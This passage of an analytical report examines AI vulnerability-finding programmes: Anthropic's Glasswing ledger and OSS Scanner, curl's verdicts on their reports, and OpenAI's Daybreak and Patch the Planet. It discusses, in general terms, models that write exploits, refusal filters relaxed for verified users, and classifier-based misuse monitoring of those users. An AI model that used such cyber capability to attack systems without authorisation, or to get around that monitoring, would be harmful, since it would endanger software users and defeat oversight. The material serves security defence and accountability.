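A finding also counts as a true positive if someone else had already reported the bug or if the maintainers won't fix it, perhaps because an attacker could hardly ever reach the code. Anthropic explains that it relies on the firms for these verdicts and learns only later, from the maintainers, whether they plan a fix. It adds that the firms sometimes make mistakes and that the number of patches is a more reliable, though slow, proxy for impact. This is a fair reason for calculating the rate this way, but a maintainer who hears of a "94% true positive rate" will probably expect 94 useful reports in every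 hundred, when some of those 94 may be duplicates or bugs that won't be fixed.

It is more troubling that only 31% of confirmed findings reached maintainers through the firms. The dashboard does not count the other 4,147 as reported by that route. Some may have turned out to be duplicates or already fixed, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs remain unreported because it lacks capacity. In May, it said 827 confirmed high or critical flaws were awaiting a report. Delay is hardest to defend for these findings, because the expensive checking is done and maintainers still can't start on a fix.

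Of the reports that went out, 63% were sent directly. The policy's promise of human review therefore holds for a minority of them, unless Anthropic's own staff checked many of the direct ones, which the dashboard does not show.

An acknowledgement means only that the maintainers replied. They may have replied that the report was wrong.

The patch figure of 12.4% is also easy to misread. Its denominator includes false positives and some reports that were only two days old. Patches count whether or not the maintainers answered the report, so the 629 may not all be among the 3,635 acknowledged reports. The totals don't separate patches by route, so outsiders can't tell whether maintainers fix the reviewed reports more often than the direct ones. Anthropic also notes that a released patch may not be widely installed.

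The dashboard also lists 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub Security Advisories, for a total of 733 identifiers. Identifiers can outnumber patches because one finding may have both kinds, and an authority may assign an identifier before a fix is ready.

The patched share was even lower when the dashboard opened in May, with 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or about 6%. Coopersmith (2026) shared these figures with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and explained that "disclosed" on the dashboard means reported to maintainers, not made public. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still early in their 90-day window. It was probably missing some patches, because maintainers often fix bugs without an advisory and Anthropic has to use Claude to look for those fixes. Maintainers were also overloaded.

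Later numbers don't support the first of these explanations well. All 1,596 reports had passed 90 days by late August. Even if all 629 patches recorded by November were for those reports, they would cover only 39% of them. Some of the early reports were later found to be duplicates or mistakes, and excluding them would raise the share, but many of the patches must be for later reports, which would lower it. Overload, with some undercounting, explains the numbers better.

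Anthropic also said in May that high- and critical-severity bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such bugs reported to them. The average can include only patched bugs, which were presumably the quickest cases, so the typical wait is probably longer.

### A public record of secret reports

Each fingerprint in the ledger comes from a record of one finding. A toy record for the flaw in libtile might look like this:

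```
{"bug_class":"oob-write","found":"2026-09-01","project":"libtile","severity":"high","title":"Image width not checked"}
```

("oob-write" is short for out-of-bounds write, the kind of error in libtile.) Anthropic puts its records in a fixed format, with the fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between them, so that two people with the same information will produce exactly the same text. It then runs the text through SHA-3-512, a standard function that turns text of any length into 512 bits, usually written as 128 letters and digits. The result is the fingerprint, or commitment hash. The same record always gives the same hash, but changing "high" to "low" gives a completely different one. There is no known practical way to recover the record from the hash or to write a second record that matches it.

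Before Anthropic reports a flaw to the maintainers, the ledger shows only a date and the hash of the full record. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and the type of bug and publishes the full record. Anyone can then download the record, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

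The toy record would be unsafe to use, because an attacker could guess it by hashing the names of a few thousand libraries with every common type of bug. Nobody could guess a real record word for word, because it also contains a description, the location in the code, technical details, steps for reproducing the flaw and a hash of the file that demonstrates it.

A match proves that the report existed in exactly this form when the hash was published. Anthropic could not have published a hash in November and then written a record to fit it after reading someone else's advisory in December. It also could not change its original severity rating unnoticed. If a security firm later revises its own rating, the published page shows the new rating next to the old one.

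The dates are weaker evidence. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its internal records, and this date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. Outsiders can be sure only of the day one of them first saw the hash. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who has followed the programme since April, reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the ledger had received just two bulk updates by early September. The committed date could therefore be months earlier than the day an outsider first saw the hash.

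A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious, since a record describing an imaginary bug can be hashed too. It also doesn't show that the flaw was new to the maintainers. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) found 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity also describes an earlier case in which another group, AISLE, had found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

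Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, which helps prevent selective publication. It can't commit to thousands of guesses and later delete the bad ones, because abandoned entries stay on the list, marked as withdrawn. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before publishing it, outsiders see only the hash and the date. They can't tell whether the model was wrong, someone else already knew of the bug, or an employee edited the record, which changed its hash.

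The ledger has also been incomplete and late. In June, Garrity could not find CVE-2026-4747 in it, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and the only CVE he had found in Anthropic's launch material. The November dashboard lists it. Ten findings were already past the 90-day deadline in June and still hidden, and another 168 were due within a month. IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026) reports that findings were still overdue in November, when Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days for those rated high or critical and planned to start publishing any still unfixed on 1 January 2027. A bare hash in the ledger may therefore belong to an unfixed flaw long past its original deadline.

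### VulnCheck's criticism

Garrity's third review of the ledger, on 9 November, was the harshest. VulnCheck reported that only 217 of 37,966 findings had been marked as fixed, which "looks like a staggering failure". Another 1,654 were marked as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the rest of the ledger's 7,349 entries were 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed and 193 not yet reported. VulnCheck also knew of attacks on only two of the flaws behind the 442 CVE records it had traced to Anthropic.

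The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all 37,966 candidates, but maintainers had never heard of most of those candidates and so could not have fixed them. As a share of the 5,087 reported findings, 217 fixes would be 4.3%. VulnCheck describes the 7,349 ledger entries as "made public", although for most of them the public can see only a hash, a status and some severity ratings. Poireault overstates the results by treating the 5,276 entries that are neither duplicates nor withdrawn as validated vulnerabilities. Most of the reports among them went out without independent validation.

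The choice of 217 is a separate problem, caused partly by Anthropic's own records. The dashboard gives 629 patches, as both KIberblick and DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) pointed out within days. The two measures also lead to opposite conclusions about progress. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes in the ledger than in its previous analysis, which used figures from late August. Over the same period, the number of patches on the dashboard rose by 208, from 421 to 629.

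Part of the gap probably comes from deliberate delay. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic generally waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, to give users time to install the patch. If the ledger marks a finding as fixed only when Anthropic publishes it, recent patches would appear in the dashboard total first. But the 45-day wait can't explain the whole gap, because the 421 patches counted in late August were all more than 60 days old by 2 November, when the ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed. Anthropic may have extended the wait for some of the remaining 200 or so, or it may not have updated their entries. Its glossary defines "patched upstream" but not "fixed". Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when his article appeared.

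By Anthropic's definition, an entry marked "duplicate" in its ledger is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Bugs that outsiders already knew about come under "withdrawn", along with several other kinds of entry. The 1,654 duplicates are therefore no evidence of rediscovery, although VulnCheck treats them as a sign that other people found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports sat waiting. Garrity's 18 flaws that were patched before they were reported do provide some evidence of it. VulnCheck's comparison table has the number of duplicates rising from two to 1,670 since the previous analysis, while the text of the same post gives 1,654. EconoTimes notes that the two earlier entries were labelled "merged", so the figures are not directly comparable.

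Anthropic acknowledges that many of the findings it reported to maintainers duplicated its other findings, and it stopped counting the duplicates in its November update. In early October it put the number of unverified reports sent in bulk at nearly 5,000, but the November total for these direct reports was 3,225. Most of the duplicates were therefore probably direct reports, and perhaps a third of the direct reports repeated something maintainers already had. Duplicates waste maintainers' time whether they come from two rival finders or from one that failed to compare its own results.

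VulnCheck also criticizes the true positive rate, which rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. Both can happen because the rate measures whether bugs are real, not whether they are new. Even if all 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries had come from the confirmed findings, 62% of the reviewed candidates would remain. The actual share is likely to be much higher because most duplicates seem to have come by the direct route, but bugs that maintainers decline to fix would lower it, and Anthropic doesn't publish how many there are. The rate also doesn't cover reports sent without review, such as those to curl, whose lead developer rejected more than half of the first 34 he assessed.

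VulnCheck did not mention that between late August and November the number of confirmed findings rose by 1,433, while the number of reviewed findings rose by only 1,368. New reviews alone can't explain this, because each can confirm at most one finding. The number of findings that had been reviewed but not confirmed fell from 432 to 367, so either the firms changed some earlier verdicts or Anthropic changed which findings it counts. In its notes on the November update, Anthropic lists three totals that fell because of duplicates and withdrawals, but not this one. At least some of the rise in the confirmation rate from 91.4% to 94.2% therefore came from revised records rather than from the model getting more accurate.

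VulnCheck's count of 442 CVE records is useful but broad. It includes any flaw VulnCheck can trace to Anthropic through CVE records, GitHub advisories, changes to the Linux kernel or the ledger, which explains how the total can exceed the 230 CVE records on the dashboard. VulnCheck's first count, in April, found 40 CVE records credited to Anthropic's researchers, of which ten came from outside collaborations and only one was explicitly tied to Glasswing. The small share of the year's CVE records that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic puts the early publicity in perspective, but it is a poor measure of the flaws' importance, because a small bug in an obscure program and one that lets an attacker forge a bank's certificate each count as one record.

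Two of the flaws are known to have been exploited, including a critical one in Ghost, a publishing platform, that let anyone read a site's database without logging in. The low number doesn't show much about whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger either, though VulnCheck takes it as evidence that it did. Private reporting is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers use them, so a successful programme would also have few exploited flaws. The count also leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed and any attacks on flaws still hidden in the ledger.

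Garrity's September criticism of the severity ratings was stronger. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic replies on the dashboard that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have when it rates a finding. It adds that the outside firms take this context into account and so tend to give lower ratings.

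The dashboard's comparison gives this little support. Claude's rating matched the firm's exactly for 88% of the 1,868 findings that the firms reviewed. Claude rated 1,430 of them high or critical, and the firms 1,411. Claude did overuse the top rating, since the firms agreed with only 170 of the 302 findings it called critical. But the firms accepted 96% of Claude's high or critical ratings in the November comparison, up from 69% in May among the flaws they judged real. One possible reason is that newer models rate flaws better. The comparison also includes only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic reports the most serious flaws first, so many findings that the firms downgraded probably never entered the ledger.

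Garrity would like Anthropic to publish the inputs to each rating under CVSS, the standard scoring system for vulnerabilities, so that outsiders could see where the model's assessments differ from the maintainers'. Ratings affect publicity, and they can also affect which candidates are reviewed first. Until a firm has looked at a candidate, Claude's rating is presumably the only one Anthropic has. With more than 28,000 candidates waiting, rating one too high can delay the review of a more dangerous flaw.

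## OSS Scanner and reports sent without human review

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans an open-source project's code and emails the results straight to its maintainers. Nobody at Anthropic or its outside security firms reads the reports first. Anthropic was already sending unreviewed findings to maintainers who asked for them, but as one-off deliveries.

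### Joining, pausing and leaving

According to Anthropic's question-and-answer page, *OSS Scanner*, the service borrows its entry criteria from OSS-Fuzz, an older Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them huge numbers of malformed inputs. Anthropic accepts established projects that matter to infrastructure or to users' security. It favours software that handles data from untrusted sources or that many other projects depend on, and it considers a project's age, licence and popularity. It usually turns down brand-new projects and modified copies of existing ones.

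The hypothetical image library libtile would probably qualify, but its volunteers might be unwise to apply. Anthropic intends the service for projects that already keep up with confirmed reports of high and critical flaws, and libtile's queue was growing by forty reports a week.

A core maintainer enrols a project by submitting a pull request (a proposed change) to OSS Scanner's public GitHub repository. The request must contain the location of the code, a contact address and a Dockerfile, which is a script that installs everything the project needs and then builds it (Cornelißen, 2026, *OSS Scanner*, KIberblick). The scan runs without internet access. Anthropic checks by hand that the applicant is a core maintainer. Without this check, an impostor could receive working attacks on the project by email. Two days after the launch, the repository listed nine projects, including Bitcoin Core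 and the package manager Homebrew.

Maintainers can pause the reports by changing one line in the project's file, or leave by deleting the project's folder. Both changes require another pull request. A project that leaves goes back to receiving only reports from Anthropic's standard disclosure process. Anthropic can also remove a project at any time.

### What a report contains and who may publish it

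After an initial scan, the maintainers receive a bundle of reports. Later scans look for new flaws and ones that earlier scans missed, and their frequency depends on demand and on how widely people use the project (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). Each report explains a suspected flaw and includes a test that reproduces it. Where possible, it also identifies the change that introduced the flaw and proposes a patch. AI agents cross-check the findings before maintainers receive them. Maintainers can tell the scanner what to test, which inputs an attacker might control, how to rate severity and what kind of patch they want.

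Unreviewed findings have no disclosure deadline. If Anthropic later confirms a finding through its human-reviewed process, a 90-day period may start when it tells the maintainers about the confirmation. Until the flaw is fixed, the maintainers must keep the report secret because the service's agreement treats it as Anthropic's confidential material.

Cornelißen thinks a deadline for unchecked findings would be unfair, but points out that without one, a real flaw can get lost among other reports with nobody asking about it. A deadline wouldn't make overloaded volunteers work faster, so the lack of anyone to follow up seems a bigger problem than the lack of a deadline.

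The agreement also makes maintainers responsible for checking every report and patch, and includes a warning that patches may be incomplete or break something. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a report and caps its total liability at $1,000. Cornelißen objects that volunteers are taking over quality control for a model whose maker can't keep up with its output. The liability terms are not unusual, since open-source licences generally disclaim liability too. The extra work is the more serious complaint, although no project has to sign up.

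### The pilot and curl's verdicts

Anthropic's main evidence for the quality of unreviewed reports is a check of 97 findings that an early version of the scanner made in 48 projects. The scanner had rated every finding high or critical. The penetration testers who normally review Anthropic's findings judged that 85 (88%) met the standard for an ordinary report. Another 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was false, so 99% were real. Anthropic expects more than 90% of the service's findings to be valid in regular use.

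The fullest public account from an enrolled project, *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), is less flattering. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, writes that a fellow maintainer enrolled the project at the end of October. On 5 November an automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities, of which the scanner had rated one medium and 44 low. The bundle of findings also contained 23 ordinary bugs.

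Four days later, VulnCheck counted 34 of these reports on curl's public issue tracker. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, and nine were still pending. VulnCheck concluded that the results cast doubt on Anthropic's true positive rate.

By 18 November the maintainers had reached an initial verdict on all 45:

| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
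| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards. It recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the very vulnerability it warned about. (VulnCheck's interim count has one more confirmed vulnerability than the final one. The maintainers may have changed their minds about a report, or VulnCheck may have included one from another finder, since several arrived that week.)

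Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described real bugs, but only 11% described vulnerabilities. The figures from wolfSSL, the cryptography library, are similar, although its maintainers were pleased with them. In Anthropic's launch material, quoted by Cornelißen, Todd Ouska of wolfSSL said that all but two of 74 reports (97%) were valid and that five (7%) became CVEs. The two projects may differ in what they count as a vulnerability.

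### Why a real bug may not be a vulnerability

Whether a bug is a vulnerability depends on the project's threat model, meaning its assumptions about who might attack the software and what those attackers can already do. The missing width check in libtile is a vulnerability because image files come from strangers. The same mistake in the code that reads libtile's settings file would crash the program in the same way. But only the computer's owner can edit that file, and an attacker who managed to edit it would usually have easier ways to do harm.

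The blog post *not a security issue* (2026), on running AI scanners over curl, describes a bug in how curl sends web forms. One function works through the parts of a form by calling itself again for each part, with no limit. A scanner exploited this with a 150,000-line configuration file that overflowed the program's memory stack. It labelled the result a bug and not a security issue because it had read curl's disclosure policy, which lists the kinds of problem that don't count. It also downgraded other findings, including small memory leaks and some crashes that a malicious server can trigger. Another project might well treat those crashes as security issues, because a crash that only ends one download in curl could let an attacker shut down a service if it happened in a program that has to run all day.

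Severity accounts for much of the remaining difference between the pilot and curl. The pilot included only findings rated high or critical, while nothing in curl's bundle was rated above medium. Cornelißen noticed in October, before curl had joined, that the pilot lacked medium and low findings, and expected those to cause most of the drudgery. Low-rated findings are also the ones that a small change in standards can reclassify, and curl had recently decided to reject more of the far-fetched cases it used to call low. Stenberg says the 11% should be read with that in mind.

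Serious vulnerabilities are also unusually hard to find in curl. Stenberg (2026) reports in *A curl audit by Aisle* that AISLE, a security company that uses its own AI tools, had spent about a year on the code, and that its work led to 35 published vulnerabilities. Anthropic's models had also helped. In the launch material, Stenberg credits the scanner with finding "one of the worst curl vulnerabilities reported in the last few years". A scan of a less examined library could easily produce a more alarming list.

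Flaws can remain after a scan finds nothing. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find no more flaws in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, says that six CVEs resulted. The article is AISLE's own advertisement, though it rests partly on Stenberg's public posts. OSS Scanner's five confirmed flaws came ten weeks later.

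Stenberg says the November reports are of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". The overlabeling looks at least partly fixable, since one scanner has already applied curl's policy and OSS Scanner accepts guidance from maintainers. It is unclear whether curl had given OSS Scanner any.

Stenberg also made the reports public before the team had assessed them. Over several days, he opened a public issue for each of the 45, under a policy curl adopted in October for minor vulnerabilities. If the agreement is as strict as Cornelißen describes, this needed Anthropic's consent, but Stenberg mentions neither consent nor a complaint. He works in the open so that anyone can question a verdict, write a patch or review one. For flaws this minor, the extra help is probably more useful than secrecy. But if the scanner underrates a serious flaw, attackers could read about it as soon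 as the maintainers do.

### Better reports and more work

Maintainers agree that AI reports have improved greatly. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, quoted by Pogorelec, calls reports from about 18 months earlier "appalling" and says that Anthropic's reports, including the raw ones, are as good as those written by people and sometimes better. Anthropic describes the same change using CyberGym, an academic test in which models look for known vulnerabilities. Models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

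The curl project had closed its bug bounty because of worthless AI submissions, but Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) says the reports are now typically accurate, "even if much too wordy". People who dislike AI often tell him to disregard anything it produces. He replies that ignoring a real vulnerability would betray curl's users. Some of the maintainers also sell support for curl, so they have a contractual duty to keep it secure.

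Maintainers spend time on a bad report only until they reject it, but a good one also requires a fix. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), curl received three or four security reports a week in September 2025, and its security team of seven dismissed most of them quickly. At that rate, the 45 reports in Anthropic's email would have taken about three months to arrive, and the team could dismiss only four of them outright. Thirteen days after the email, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed and nobody had analysed the 23 ordinary ones. Curl has far more people and experience than most projects. Libtile's volunteers, who can handle ten reports a week, would need more than a month for the same 45 even if nothing else arrived.

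Stenberg also says the reports take time to handle because they are always excessively long, even when the problem is simple. A few of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the report and write the fix. Many of the bugs were theoretical, meaning no user had ever run into them.

Arapov says that when a report includes a working exploit, an engineer can verify it right away and the job is basically done. That is true of confirming the bug, but an exploit is much less help in judging whether the flaw matters to the project's users or whether a patch will break something else.

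Stenberg still thinks joining was reasonable. If curl hadn't asked for the reports, someone else with a capable model would probably have found the same bugs and reported them one at a time. But he says the project may reconsider if the findings remain so trivial. Anthropic says other maintainers had asked it to slow down as early as May.

Stenberg describes working with AISLE much more warmly. AISLE also finds flaws with AI, but its employees have also written several dozen changes to curl, and Stenberg credits the "team of skilled humans" behind the findings. AISLE also worked on curl for a year and found more serious flaws, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human involvement.

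### Donations and credits

Anthropic has supported open-source security mostly by providing access to its models. It gave $4 million in direct donations in April. In August it set aside $35 million, all of it in credits, for the Defender Advantage Fund, which supports organisations that help maintainers. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the fund starts with a few large pilot grants. Recipients can use the credits to patch known flaws in widely used projects, to automate scanning and patching in ways that others can copy, or to redesign software so that whole classes of attack no longer work. OSS Scanner's free scans are in addition to this funding. OpenAI also supports maintainers.

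TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) objects that "credits are not maintainers" and that the fund helps projects that already have people to run the models. Anthropic acknowledges that open-source developers face "severe resource shortages".

Credits can ease the shortage of time. With enough of them, a project could have a model compare new reports with old ones, apply the project's security policy, cut each report to a page, and draft and test a patch. At curl, the maintainers didn't recognise the vulnerability claimed in 40 of 45 reports, and better sorting alone would have saved days of work.

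Credits can't replace someone who knows the code well enough to reject a bad patch. For example, a hurried volunteer who trusted curl's backwards report could have added a vulnerability to software that billions of people use indirectly.

Cash can pay for such people, but if an experienced engineer costs $200,000 a year, $4 million would employ only twenty for one year, for all the world's open-source software. The credits could bring in more people indirectly if the organisations that receive them assign their own engineers to write and review patches, as AISLE did for curl. Whether the fund relieves maintainers therefore depends heavily on what Anthropic asks of recipients, and the August announcement does not require them to provide staff.

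Small projects have the most to gain from such help. Cornelißen argues that OSS Scanner serves the projects that need it least, such as PostgreSQL, OpenSSL and curl, which can already handle confirmed reports. A library that two people maintain in the evenings stays in the slower queue, where reports of its flaws wait for one of Anthropic's reviewers. If it enrolled, its maintainers would get the reports sooner but would have to check them all themselves.

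## OpenAI's Daybreak and Patch the Planet

Daybreak is OpenAI's counterpart to Project Glasswing. It gives approved users AI models and tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. One part of it, Patch the Planet, provides open-source maintainers with security engineers who check the findings before writing patches.

### From Aardvark to Daybreak

Daybreak grew partly out of Aardvark, an AI agent that OpenAI had run on its own code for several months before announcing a private beta in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the agent first reads a whole codebase and writes a threat model for it. It then checks each commit (a recorded change to the code) against that model, and goes through older commits when it first connects to a project. It tries to trigger any suspected vulnerability in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash does no harm. OpenAI's coding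 agent, Codex, drafts a patch, which Aardvark scans and attaches to the finding for a person to review.

In OpenAI's tests, Aardvark found 92% of the known or planted flaws in a set of projects. That figure doesn't show how many false alarms Aardvark also raised.

In March 2026 OpenAI renamed the agent Codex Security and began opening it to paying ChatGPT customers. Over the previous 30 days it had scanned 1.2 million commits and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. OpenAI said false positive rates had fallen by more than half during the beta, but didn't give the rates.

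By late June the service had scanned more than 30,000 codebases, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic check had judged more than 500,000 fixed. The human-reviewed figure is easier to trust, because OpenAI doesn't explain how its automatic check distinguishes repairs from other cases. A finding can also disappear from a later scan because someone deleted the code or the scanner missed the flaw the second time.

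Meanwhile, OpenAI had been working out who should be allowed to use its models for this kind of work. In February it began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from the code's owner or from someone planning to attack it, so a filter that blocks the attacker also blocks the owner. The pilot relaxed the filters for people who had verified their identity.

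According to Yellow's *Is OpenAI's Daybreak The Start Of An AI Cybersecurity Arms Race?*, OpenAI launched Daybreak on 11 May 2026, combining Codex Security with three levels of model access. OpenAI later reduced these to two options, Blue and Red, for approved users.

### Blue, Red and the case for broad access

Daybreak Blue gives users OpenAI's general-purpose models for defensive work such as reviewing code, investigating vulnerabilities and writing fixes. The models refuse fewer requests from these users than from ordinary customers. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for writing exploits and for authorised attacks on a client's systems. OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* mentions additional verification and access controls for Red.

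OpenAI's June test results suggest why. Its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was only slightly better than the ordinary GPT-5.5 at reproducing known vulnerabilities, scoring 85.6% against 81.8% on the CyberGym test. The gap was wider at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, where GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 26%.

In the February pilot, individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team through their OpenAI representative. An applicant's purpose is harder to establish in advance than their identity, so OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring what users do. Automated classifiers look for suspicious activity, and approved users still may not steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. For the security firms in its partner programme, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*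 (2026) lists identity checks, agreed limits on each test, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the work. These descriptions are general, and an applicant would learn more from Anthropic's published requirements.

OpenAI thinks defenders of every kind should have powerful models, but wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". It notes that many organisations run important software without a round-the-clock security team. It also expected other developers to release capable models soon, including some that anyone could download, and wanted defenders to have OpenAI's models before then. In June it added that such capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few".

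OpenAI named its first 17 participants on 16 April. Eight were banks or investment firms: Bank of America, BlackRock, BNY, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and US Bank. The others were Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, iVerify, NVIDIA, Oracle, Palo Alto Networks, SpecterOps and Zscaler. Five of the 17 had also been announced as Glasswing launch partners nine days earlier.

In April, an organisation that Anthropic hadn't chosen could not use Mythos Preview at all, whereas a developer unknown to OpenAI could use its ordinary models, verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and apply for further access. OpenAI also reserved its most permissive model for a selected group, but it gave a much larger group lower levels of access. By September it counted 2,000 approved "organizations and workspaces", compared with roughly 200 Glasswing members, although one company may have several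 workspaces. The two approaches became more similar in October, when Anthropic let individuals apply for its lowest tier.

Giving more people access creates more accounts that someone might steal or obtain under false pretences, which makes the monitoring more important. One way to avoid this is to give people the model's results without access to the model. Since June, OpenAI has let approved security firms use its models in their products and services without giving the firms' customers direct access. Anthropic announced a similar arrangement in August.

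Many of the smaller organisations OpenAI wants to reach can't afford to run the models. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, and aimed for recipients to use it within six months. The programme is starting in the United States and gives priority to water utilities, electric grid operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers.

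The announcement doesn't break down the sum, and TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* describes it only as credits. The breakdown matters to a small-town water utility, which may have nobody able to interpret a scan and change the equipment without interrupting the water supply. OpenAI seems aware of this and has begun a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among state and local bodies. The pilot combines access with guided training and hands-on help.

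### How Patch the Planet works

OpenAI started Patch the Planet on 22 June 2026 with Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second in the AI Cyber Challenge. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, and Calif, which specialises in vulnerability research, help sort findings, coordinate disclosure and look for more flaws.

Each engagement starts with the maintainers explaining what they need and how they want to receive reports. An engineer from Trail of Bits then spends a week on the project. The models produce candidate findings, and the engineers reproduce the evidence, check it against the project's documentation and threat model, remove duplicates and reassess the severity. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits reviewed every security issue by hand before a maintainer saw it. The engineers also write patches in the form the project prefers.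 Maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws.

If libtile took part, its volunteers might receive one report with an explanation of the missing width check, an image that demonstrates the bug, and a patch, instead of twenty crash files and a guess at the severity. They would also get six months of ChatGPT Pro, credits, and conditional access to Codex Security.

Software does some of the sorting before the engineers start. One system that Trail of Bits built identifies the kind of mistake behind each of a set of old CVE records and searches other projects for similar mistakes. Each candidate must pass two separate checks for false positives and a check for duplicates before an engineer sees it. Another system gives the same inputs to several programs that implement the same standard. If one encryption library accepts a certificate that another rejects, at least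 one of them may have a bug.

Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the engineers opened 64 pull requests and 51 issues in the first week, across 19 projects including curl, Python, Go and the encryption library pyca/cryptography. Maintainers merged 37 of the pull requests and closed 19 of the issues with a fix. The public count excludes reports sent privately. It also includes much work other than vulnerability repair, such as an automatic security check for python.org's release process, new features for a set of encryption libraries and a clearer confirmation message for administrators of Python's package index. Trail of Bits thinks its best contributions may not have been bug or security fixes.

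Some maintainers wrote their own patches. The developers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, received a private report of several problems, including one that could make saved cookies apply more widely after a reload. They wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours.

GPT-5.5-Cyber took less than a day to build a system for fuzzing the compression library zlib, the same technique that Google's OSS-Fuzz uses. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its specialists would have needed two to three weeks, while OpenAI says "at least several weeks".

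By autumn, the running tally on Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* was 72 codebases and 2,055 issues. Engineers had written patches for 679 of the issues, and maintainers had accepted 472. OpenAI's *Daybreak* gives lower figures, probably from an earlier date: 65 codebases, 1,885 issues, 661 patches and 458 acceptances. The best-known flaws found under the programme were in the programming language PHP and became public in October.

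Maintainers had thus accepted patches for 23% of the issues, almost twice the 12% of Anthropic's reports that had led to a patch by November. The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of Patch the Planet, because its projects asked to take part. But maintainers have less left to do when they receive a finished patch. Accepting 70% of the patches offered, with the rest still open, is a good record.

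Still, 1,376 confirmed issues, two-thirds of the total, had no patch. One maintainer quoted on the page now has hundreds of actionable reports, and another expects to need a while to get through theirs. A week of expert help doesn't clear the backlog, but it is affordable. One engineer-week for each of the 1,000 projects that Anthropic had scanned by May would take about twenty engineers working for a year, roughly the number that Anthropic's April donations could have paid for. A consultancy would charge more, and clearing the remaining two-thirds would take longer.

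Trail of Bits has also applied the same approach to flaws that have already been fixed. Developers usually repair the newest version of a program first, while most people run an older, more stable one. Adapting the fix to older versions is called backporting, and overworked volunteers often never get to it. In September, one supported older branch of the Linux kernel lacked fixes for 2,006 known CVEs, although newer branches had them. By 29 October the project had helped get fixes for 149 CVEs into stable kernel releases, according to Trail of Bits (2026). Some patches already fitted the older code, and someone only had to request them. For the others, agents adapt and test the fix, and an engineer spends half an hour to three hours preparing and reviewing it. Backporting a fix may help the hospital with the old scan viewer more than finding another flaw would.

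### Reporting flaws without a deadline

OpenAI's rules for reporting flaws in other people's software contain no disclosure deadline. OpenAI introduced the rules in June 2025 in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, saying that its models would find more bugs, and more complicated ones, and that lasting fixes might take longer and require closer cooperation. In its Aardvark announcement, OpenAI added that rigid timelines can put pressure on developers.

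Google set deadlines to create that pressure. OpenAI's policy omits them, which makes sense for volunteers like libtile's. But the policy also covers commercial software, and a large vendor may prefer to spend its engineers' time on new features rather than fixes.

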